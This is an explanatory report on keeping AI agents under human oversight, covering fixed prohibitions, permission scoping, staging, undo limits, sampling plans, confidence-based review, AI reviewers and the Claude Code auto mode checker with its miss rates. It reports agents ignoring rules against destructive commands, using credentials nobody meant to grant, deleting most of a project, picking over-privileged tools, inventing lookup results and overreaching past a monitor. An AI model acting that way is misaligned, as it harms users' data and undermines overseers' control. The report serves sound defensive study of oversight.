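PocketOS had a rule against this, an instruction to the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But a written rule works only if the agent follows it. In 38 of the 290 reports, the agent had ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction was lost when the software shortened a long conversation. A *fixed prohibition* is stronger because other software enforces it, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

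Permissions can make many prohibitions unnecessary. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable it becomes. Companies usually give employees permissions by job, because nobody has time to set them for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can work out suitable permissions for each one. But the PocketOS agent used a key that nobody had meant to give it, so a company also has to keep its other credentials out of the agent's reach.

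Agents don't reliably choose the narrower option on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes another test, in which agents did this more often after a temporary failure. The PocketOS agent had also just met an obstacle.

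A permission can also restrict how an agent uses a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on the recipient of a message, the amount of a payment and the data that a tool returns. The company could allow the agent to send each report only to the address on that customer's account. This would prevent the agent from sending one customer's debt information to another, but it would not prevent reports with the wrong interest rate, because the agent has permission to write reports.

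Strict rules can block legitimate work. In the tests for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Google's Gemini agent completed only 75% of 112 simple file tasks, mostly because a fixed policy blocked its access to files outside the project folder. Three other agents each completed at least 96%. People may respond by turning the protection off. One user disabled an agent's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

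A system can ask the user to approve each extra permission instead of refusing it outright, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that people tend to approve broad access to get on with their work. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging a permission system by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents.

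### Staging an agent's changes

An agent can have wide freedom to change things if its changes are *staged*, meaning held in a separate copy until someone accepts them. The researchers who collected the 290 reports built a staging system called YoloFS, which sits between an agent and the files on a Linux computer.

When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own version, so it can keep working as if the change were real. After each command, YoloFS saves a *snapshot* of that version and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The later snapshots remain available in case going back was a mistake. The agent can't accept its own changes, so at the end the user reviews the net result and accepts it, discards it or leaves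 it for later.

Once an agent has read a password, staging can't undo it, so YoloFS also lets the user set rules for files and folders. A rule can allow access, block it, permit reading but not writing, or make the agent wait for an answer. If no answer comes, YoloFS blocks access.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One command was supposed to check the code for mistakes but deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it, and returned to an earlier snapshot. The list of changed files seems to have been enough, at least in projects of 10 to 41 lines of code, where a missing file is easy to notice.

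In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a program's source code to a release folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of releasing software. The original files were still safe because the changes were waiting for the user's approval. But the experiment did not test whether the user would have rejected them, and the user might well have found the agent's explanation reasonable.

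Staging postpones the review but doesn't make the reviewer better at it. If the supervisor of the customer reports releases the whole folder without noticing the error in the interest rate, staging has not helped. It does help if anyone notices the error while the reports are still in the folder, because the company can then correct them before a customer sees them.

Staging can also reduce interruptions, since an agent needs no approval for changes that the user can still discard. On the 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed 99% of the tasks with it and 98% without. OpenAI's Codex also needed 0.4 without YoloFS, so staging is not the only way to keep interruptions low. A program played the user and approved every request, so the tests measured how often people would have to make decisions but not how well they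 would make them.

YoloFS also covers only files. An email or a payment leaves the computer at once, unless the software that sends it has its own staging area.

### What undo can't restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exactly reversing an action: the earlier state was saved in full, the person or agent undoing the change has the authority to restore that state, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. The paper sorts actions into five classes, which might apply to the customer reports as follows.

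| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an invoice |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft after saving the old version |
| Compensable at a known cost | Adding a wrong charge that the company can later credit |
| Hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access to the accounts |
| Irreversible | Emailing a report to a customer |

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. These labels are tentative. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 with an AI system's help, the new ratings matched the draft in only 75 cases, and most of the others put the tool in a more serious class.

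Undoing an error can also destroy good work. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and someone else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the old file removed both changes. A program that merged the versions could remove only the agent's edit, but if both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. Similarly, restoring Monday's customer records on Friday would remove the wrong interest charges but also four days of genuine payments. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later work there is to preserve when reversing it.

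A company can only try to make up for a mistaken message or payment. It can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first report and may have paid the wrong amount or complained to a regulator. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements as irreversible and recommends that any undo screen clearly mark the effects it can't reverse. Otherwise, users may take more risks because they believe they can undo the effects.

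Even restoring everything would not always be enough, because the agent may repeat its mistake, as it probably would have in most of the 95 failed runs described earlier. Many systems also have no way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other records between tasks, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Limits on size and speed

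Amazon's storage service, S3, failed on 28 February 2017 after an employee entered a wrong input to a command. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the employee was following an established procedure to take a few servers out of use, but the command removed too many, including some that S3 needed to find customers' files. No AI was involved. The command ran at 9:37 a.m., customers could not read their files until 12:26 p.m., and the service returned to normal at 1:54 p.m. Part of the delay arose because Amazon had not fully restarted these systems in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected.

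Amazon changed its server-removal tool in two ways. The tool now removes servers more slowly, which gives people time to notice an error. It also blocks any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity, which limits the harm even if nobody notices. Suppose a system has 100 servers and needs at least 80, and someone who wants to remove 5 types 50. If the tool removes one server a minute and somebody notices and stops it after 15 minutes, 15 servers are gone. If nobody notices, the tool eventually removes all 50 without the minimum, but stops after 20 with it.

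Amazon also sped up its plans to divide S3 into smaller independent parts, so that a failure in one would affect fewer customers.

A limit protects only the systems that have it. Railway's 48-hour delay covered its website but not its programming interface, and Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit that its London desk lacked. After the 2017 failure, Amazon said it was checking its other tools for similar gaps. But during its October 2025 outage, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service, and AWS said in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* that it would limit how much capacity the checks could remove. Such a limit also slows the removal of equipment that really is faulty.

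Releasing a change in small steps limits how many people it reaches before anyone can react. The internet company Cloudflare had major outages in late 2025 after it sent faulty settings to hundreds of data centres almost at once. InfoQ (2026) describes Cloudflare's plan to release such changes gradually, watch for problems at each stage and automatically reverse any that fail. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that does this by default.

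Releasing work in stages works well for obvious faults, like a crashing server, but less well for faults that are hard to notice, like a wrong interest rate in a customer's report. Suppose a company sends the first ten reports and waits a few days, and each customer has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake and complaining. If nobody complains, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, the company sends the rest. Starting with 30 customers would reduce that probability to about 4%, but 30 people would have received a wrong report.

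### Pausing by count or by clock

A company can also make the agent stop after a set number of reports, or at set times, until someone has checked its work. Suppose every report contains the old interest rate, and the supervisor checks one report at each pause and always recognises the error. A check after every 20 reports then allows at most 20 wrong ones, while a daily check allows more the faster the agent works.

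Supervisors don't always recognise an error. If each check has the same independent chance of finding it, the average number of wrong reports is

reports between checks ÷ detection rate.

| When the supervisor checks | Detection rate 100% | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every 20 reports, at any speed | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| Once a day, 60 reports a day | 60 | 100 | 150 |
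| Once a day, 600 reports a day | 600 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Imperfect detection multiplies the damage by the same factor under both rules, but the daily check starts from a much larger number when the agent is fast. Imperfect detection also means that more than 20 reports can be wrong. At a 60% detection rate, the error has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of surviving three checks, by which time 60 reports are wrong. If the supervisor believes the old rate is correct, the checks will never stop the agent. The company would need a second limit that doesn't depend on the supervisor's judgement, such as requiring a colleague to approve a report before the agent goes beyond 100.

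These pauses suit recurring errors. Checking one report in 20 will probably miss a miscount of one customer's invoices. A count is also a poor measure of risk when items differ in size. For payments, the agent should stop after a certain total value, since one large wrong transfer could do more harm than hundreds of small ones.

The reports should stay in staging until the check is over. Otherwise, the pause limits the number of wrong reports to 20, but customers may already have all 20. The agent must also stop during the check. If it writes 600 reports in an eight-hour day and continues during a 15-minute check, it will finish about 19 more, nearly doubling the number at risk.

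Stopping for checks takes away much of the benefit of a faster agent. An agent that can write 600 reports a day takes 16 minutes to write 20, then waits 15 minutes for the check, so it finishes only about 310 a day. The supervisor has time for 24 checks a day, so even an agent that wrote instantly could not produce more than 480 reports. Checking after every 50 reports would raise the 600-a-day agent's output to about 436, but an error could then affect 50 reports before anyone could find it.

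## Which work should people check, and when can they check less?

The supervisor of the customer reports has time to check 24 of the 60 reports the agent writes each day, and has been picking them at random. Picking the riskiest reports would catch more errors in the same time. On average, a check prevents

chance that the report is wrong × detection rate × harm if the error escapes.

The harm from an error depends on what is at stake and how easily the company could reverse the effects. A supervisor should check a report with a 2% chance of an error that would take 50 hours to sort out before one with a 10% chance of an error that would take an hour. The expected harm is 60 minutes for the first report and 6 minutes for the second. The supervisor also has to check any irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, before it happens.

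Suppose 12 of the 60 reports involve a foreign currency or a recently changed contract, and these contain two of the day's three errors on average. The supervisor checks all 12, plus 12 of the other 48 at random, and catches

(2 + 1 × 12/48) × 0.6 = 1.35

errors a day, compared with 0.72 when all the checks are random. If the 12 reports turn out to be no riskier than the rest, the supervisor still catches 0.72, so the guess costs nothing. The random checks are also the only way to find out that the supervisor's idea of what is risky is wrong.

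Missing sources are another sign of risk. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the failure began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. Software can flag figures that have no source. An AI reviewer could also help pick out work for people to check, though it makes errors too.

### When the agent's confidence decides

Agents can also report a confidence level for each result. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these levels are a good way to choose cases for review. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Clinicians would review the answers below a confidence threshold, and the hospital would accept the rest unread. The researchers chose each system's threshold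 using half of the cases, then used the other half to test whether they could be 95% confident that at least 76% of the final answers would be right.

| System | Right without review | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 60% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 68% | 29.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 68% | 33.9% |
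| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 71% | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 56% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to meet the same requirement. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, this ability was essentially unrelated to accuracy, so a company can't infer it from an ordinary benchmark score.

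Part of the gap may be due to chance. Qwen's confidence was slightly more informative than MiniMax's, yet Qwen needed nearly twice as much review because many of its answers shared the same confidence value, and the nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the requirement. But Sonnet 5 also ended up with more right answers than GPT-5.4 (an estimated 85.6% against 82.8%), so its advantage is probably real.

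High confidence was still a poor reason to skip a check. The reported figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's answers that bypassed review were wrong, as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's.

Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review cases, but assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. They then calculated how far this figure could fall before each system missed the requirement. The limit was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If the systems were as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, both would meet the requirement with reviewers who corrected 60% of the wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. With reviewers who corrected 40%, GPT-5.4 would miss the requirement and Sonnet 5 would be borderline.

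The requirement of 76% is also low. With a requirement of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. This is partly because the researchers added a safety margin of five percentage points when choosing thresholds, which raised the real target to 90%, the same figure they had assumed for reviewers.

An agent's confidence is least useful for finding errors in its instructions. An agent that accepts last year's interest rate as current has no reason to be less confident in the reports that use it. It is therefore safer to check more when an agent expresses doubt than to check less when it is confident. Somebody also has to act on the doubts. In 14 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent voiced uncertainty, for example by asking for verification, and nobody acted on it.

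### Samples for recurring and scattered errors

Suppose the supervisor checks one report in ten at random and recognises an error 60% of the time. If the same error is in every report, each report has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% chance of exposing it. On average, the supervisor finds it after

1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 17 reports,

and has a 95% chance of finding it within 49, which is less than a day's work for the agent. But the same sample catches only 6% of scattered errors, and the other 94% escape.

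A recurring error is easy to find because any report can reveal it. Ten checks have a better than 99.9% chance of exposing it, whether the agent has written 60 reports or 6,000. For scattered errors, the share caught depends on the share of reports the supervisor checks. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the supervisor can find a recurring error with the same number of checks but needs ten times as many to catch the same share of scattered errors.

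The calculation for recurring errors assumes that the supervisor doesn't make the same mistake, so someone else should do at least one of the ten checks, using the signed contract.

Some errors recur only within a small group of reports, such as those for the three customers who pay in a foreign currency. A random sample of six reports out of 60 has a 72% chance of missing all three. The supervisor can avoid this by sorting the reports into types and checking at least one of each, preferably early in the run. This works only for differences that someone has thought of, which is another reason to keep some of the sample random.

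### Inspecting work in batches

People can also use a sample to decide what to do with the reports that nobody opened. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed a form of *acceptance sampling* for factory goods. An inspector checks a few items from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. If the sample has more, the inspector checks every item in the batch and corrects the faulty ones.

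Suppose the company holds the customer reports in batches of 200, and the supervisor checks 20 from each. A single error triggers a full inspection. If a share *p* of the reports are wrong, the batch passes with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. With perfect checks, errors can get out only in the 180 unchecked reports of a batch that passes, so the average share of wrong reports after inspection is

*p* × (1 − *p*)²⁰ × 180/200.

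The error rate that remains after checking never exceeds about 1.6%, however bad the agent's work is. It peaks when the agent's own error rate is about 5%. When errors are rarer, there are few to miss, and when they are much more common, nearly every batch fails and gets a full inspection.

The guarantee fails if the supervisor finds only 60% of the errors. More bad batches pass, and even a full inspection leaves 40% of the errors in place.

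| Reports wrong before inspection | Wrong afterwards, perfect checks | Wrong afterwards, 60% detection | Average checks per batch, perfect checks | Average checks per batch, 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 53 | 40 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 80 | 59 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 135 | 102 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 178 | 148 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 8.8% | 198 | 186 |

When the supervisor catches 60% of errors, the share of wrong reports has no useful upper limit and keeps rising as the agent gets worse. This supervisor also has less work than one who catches every error, because fewer batches fail. A manager who looked only at pass rates and workload would prefer the less accurate supervisor.

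Inspecting failed batches can also use up all the review time. The agent writes 200 reports in three and a third days, and the supervisor can check 80 in that time. At a 5% error rate, the scheme requires more than 80 checks with either detection rate. Inspecting one batch in full takes 3,000 minutes, or more than eight working days, during which the agent writes another 500 reports.

A company can have an agent rewrite a whole batch of reports for almost nothing, which a factory usually can't do with its products. This works well if someone has found the cause of the errors, such as a wrong rate in the instruction. If nobody has, repeating the work until a batch passes defeats the purpose of checking a sample. At a 5% error rate, a batch has a 36% chance of passing a perfect check of 20 reports by luck, so one will pass after about three attempts on average and still contain about nine wrong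 reports.

### How Utah loosens review

Once an agent has done well for a while, a supervisor may want to check less of its work. A medical pilot in Utah reduces checking in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

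| Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Prescriptions already sent, once a week |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

In the last stage, physicians review a monthly sample as well as the cases that the system escalates because it is uncertain, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Reviewing the sample can reveal mistakes that the system made confidently and so would not have escalated.

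Utah has also limited what can go wrong. The system can choose from only eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it excludes some patients for safety, including those who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Utah's Office of AI Policy, explains that the state is less willing to test a medical use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

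Lighter review depends on more than the number of patients. According to the office, pilots move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". A system typically has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before it can advance. Nolla must report that rate, and must report any harm to a patient within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The office also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human.

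The strength of an agreement rate as evidence depends on who measures it and how. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. Human Progress reports that in the first review, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and for 97% of those recommendations, at least one of two physicians agreed. This standard is lenient because, if the physicians judged independently, each could have disagreed with 17% of the renewals and the rate would still have been 97%. Reviewers also considered 31% of the system's escalations too cautious, which is a less serious kind of mistake.

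Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements. The state has begun an independent review.

### What a run of clean checks proves

If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent, perfect checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so *n* clean checks give 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

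| Clean checks in a row | Error rate below, perfect checks | Error rate below, 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 23% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |

Even if a reviewer checks 500 prescriptions perfectly and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about one in 170. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Imperfect checks are weaker evidence because some of the prescriptions that pass contain errors the reviewer missed.

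The Utah pilot will probably not go 100 cases without a disagreement between the system and doctors. Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in its own tests. If the true rate of disagreement is 4%, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases is less than 2%. Four disagreements in 100 cases would show only that the rate is below about 9%, and 20 in 500 would show only that it is below about 6%. Some disagreements would be reasonable differences of opinion, since doctors also disagree with each other.

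The monthly samples will provide less evidence about any particular month. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains 100, and finding no errors in it can't rule out a 2% error rate that month. With monthly reviews, a recurring fault that appears just after one review could also affect a month of prescriptions before the next, unless a patient or pharmacist notices it.

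Showing that an agent needs no checking takes many checks. In the example where checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85%, Lijo calculates that a supervisor would have to check 352 outputs with perfect accuracy and find no errors to establish that the rate is lower. At 24 checks a day, that would take the supervisor of the customer reports nearly 15 working days.

### New versions and new kinds of work

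These calculations assume that future cases will resemble the ones people checked and that the same system will handle them. A new version of the model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not. The old version's record is some evidence about a close successor, but the rule of three no longer gives a valid limit on the error rate.

Chatrath and colleagues recommend a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools, its surroundings or the kinds of cases it receives. A company that changes only its target or its estimate of what review costs can recalculate from the old results. For the customer reports, the company could start a new test by running the new version on reports people have already checked and having the supervisor read only those that come out differently. The supervisor would still need to check some new reports, because the old ones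 may contain errors that everyone missed.

New kinds of cases need their own evidence. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after filling 250 prescriptions in total, but Utah's Office of AI Policy now requires 250 in each group of medications before review of that group can loosen. Under the old rule, Doctronic could have qualified with only five prescriptions for heart medication. Even if reviewers had found no errors in those five, the error rate for heart medication could have been as high as 45%. Similarly, the supervisor can infer little about the first customer who pays in yen from 500 good reports on domestic customers.

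Review also has to become stricter again if the work gets worse. In 1943, Dodge published a sampling plan for continuous production that does this automatically. In one version, the supervisor would check every report until 50 in a row were clean, then check one in ten at random, and return to checking every report after finding an error. If the checks caught every error, the supervisor would check about 16% of all reports in the long run if 1% were wrong, and 59% if 5% were wrong. This supervisor doesn't have time to check 59%. If the plan requires more checks than people can do, the agent has to slow down.

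### Planting errors to test reviewers

All these plans depend on the detection rate, which the supervisor can't observe directly. A company can measure it by planting known errors in some of the reports that the supervisor checks. If the supervisor finds 60% of the planted errors and 0.72 real ones a day, the 24 checked reports probably contain

0.72 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2

real errors, an error rate of 5%. Without the planted errors, the supervisor might conclude that the rate was only 3%.

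Precise estimates take time. If the supervisor finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81% (95% confidence interval). Finding 60 of 100 would narrow this to about 50 to 70%, but planting 100 errors at one per working day would take about five months. A company with several supervisors could get an average for the team sooner.

Airports already test their staff this way. Software called *threat image projection* adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. It records whether the screener reports the threat, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial.

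Planting errors may also help people stay alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In laboratory searches published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep looking for rare targets afterwards. Like the other image-search research, this finding applies better to approval prompts than to customer reports. A company could occasionally show its staff a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers. If planted errors make people more careful, the detection rate measured with them will be higher than the rate during periods without them.

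The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos caught large planted errors about twice as often as smaller ones, so a company could raise or lower its measured catch rate by choosing the size of the errors it plants. The agent's past mistakes are a better source than invented ones, although they include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

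The person who plants the errors should also work from different information than the supervisor. For example, a colleague with the signed contracts could put last year's interest rate into a few correct reports. If the supervisor passed those reports and objected to the unaltered ones, the colleague would learn that the supervisor had a false belief about the rate before it got into the next instruction.

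## Can AI reviewers extend human oversight?

An *AI reviewer*, an AI system that checks another AI system's work or actions, could read all 60 customer reports each day and pass on only the ones that look wrong. The supervisor could then spend all 360 minutes on those reports.

Suppose the AI reviewer finds 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good reports. On an average day, it flags 1.8 of the three wrong reports and about 2.9 good ones. Checking these takes the supervisor about 70 minutes, which leaves time for 19 of the unflagged reports. If the supervisor confirms every real error among the flags and finds 60% of the errors in the other reports they open, 0.95 errors go undetected instead of 2.28. But a reviewer that flagged 40% of the good reports would fill the supervisor's whole day, and the supervisor would probably start dismissing flags without checking them.

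AI reviewers also don't tire. In the experiment where professional testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, Anthropic's automated check blocked the same share throughout.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the supervisor finds 60% of the errors the AI reviewer missed, because some errors are hard for both to find. If the error is in the instruction, an AI reviewer that works from the same instruction will pass all 60 reports.

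### A checker for an agent's actions

The automated check in that experiment is part of auto mode, now the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, because the user can review and reverse the edits. Most other actions, such as running a command, first go to a separate AI model, which quickly allows or blocks them and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews the action again with more reasoning and may then allow it.

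The checker receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they can't lead the checker to approve a bad action. In the company's security tests, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning had accepted the false claim that the environment was simulated. Hiding the reasoning might not have prevented this, because the instructions contained the same false claim.

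When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands control to the user.

In March 2026, Anthropic measured the checker's mistakes on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

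| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. The quick decision alone would block about 85 harmless actions. With the second look, the checker would block about four harmless actions and four dangerous ones, and let one dangerous action through. A user who reviewed every action by hand might have to read 1,000 prompts to find the same five.

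The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30%. The 52 cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, since each was an action that an employee had rejected or somebody had flagged afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The checker has to judge consent from the user's words alone. The user could clarify in seconds, but nobody asks because the checker assumes the user has already agreed. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

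Anthropic describes the checker as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run an agent with no checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approve each action. The company's later experiment with professional testers suggests that few people are that careful.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. An AI model also graded the harm, which further weakens the evidence.

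None of these figures measures whether the agent's work is correct. If an agent writes last year's interest rate into 60 reports in its own folder, the checker would not examine any of those actions.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose a company adds a second AI reviewer for finished reports, and each reviewer finds 60% of the errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If their misses are correlated, the second reviewer finds only

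60% × (1 − correlation)

of the errors that the first one missed. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same errors.

| Correlation between misses | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 16% |
| 0.39 | 37% | 25% |
| 0.56 | 26% | 29% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% |

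The two middle values come from experiments in which AI models judged short texts, so they may not hold for customer reports. The lower one is from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

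9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority verdict was right for 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

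People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some "wrong" answers may have been reasonable minority views. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were also worth about two votes on a test with definite right answers, in which they chose the better of two responses.

Newer models are more accurate but can share even more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 choices between two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. All three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

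Choosing reviewers from different companies may not help much. In the same study, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's models (0.40). But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found a clearer difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

Weaker models made quite different errors from the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But they were wrong about a third of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 models was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the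 same wrong answer 87% of the time.

AI models' errors overlap more with each other than with people's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models. Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer of three people was right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Somebody who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore have answered 78.0% correctly.

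The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was, but found none that was reliable. On average, even the best rules did slightly worse than always using the more accurate source. This weakens the hope that AI can handle the easy cases and leave people the few that matter, because someone or something must first identify those few.

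People also corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors when they had its help. On the questions it got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time on their own and 20.6% of the time when they saw its list of possible answers. The study was not designed to prove that the help caused the drop, but the result is a good reason for a supervisor to judge some reports before looking at the AI reviewer's verdict.

### Can safety appear to improve while errors grow?

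In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that cheap AI review can create false confidence. In their economic model, a task counts as verifiable if checking the result costs less than the company is willing to pay. AI reviewers lower this cost, so more work counts as verified. But if the reviewer has the same faults as the AI agent that did the work, the results can move further from what people wanted while the share of work counted as verified holds steady or rises.

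For example, suppose the company replaces the supervisor who checks the customer reports with an AI reviewer that finds 60% of planted errors. The company doesn't know that the reviewer shares the misunderstandings behind half of the agent's real errors and never catches those errors. Because the reviewer now checks every report, the company feels safe enough to double the number of reports.

| | Supervisor, 60 reports a day | AI reviewer, 60 reports a day | AI reviewer, 120 reports a day |
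|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Escaped errors the company expects | 2.28 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Escaped errors in reality | 2.28 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

In this example, errors increase because the company delegates more, not because it replaces the supervisor. The company based the decision to delegate more on a detection rate that did not apply to the agent's real errors.

Catalini and colleagues argue from theory, without data on how companies behave, and they assume that shared faults have a large effect. Results from Kohli and from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim make shared faults plausible, but don't show how often companies respond by delegating more. If the reviewer's errors were mostly independent, the same increase in coverage would be a real improvement.

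### Tests on finished work

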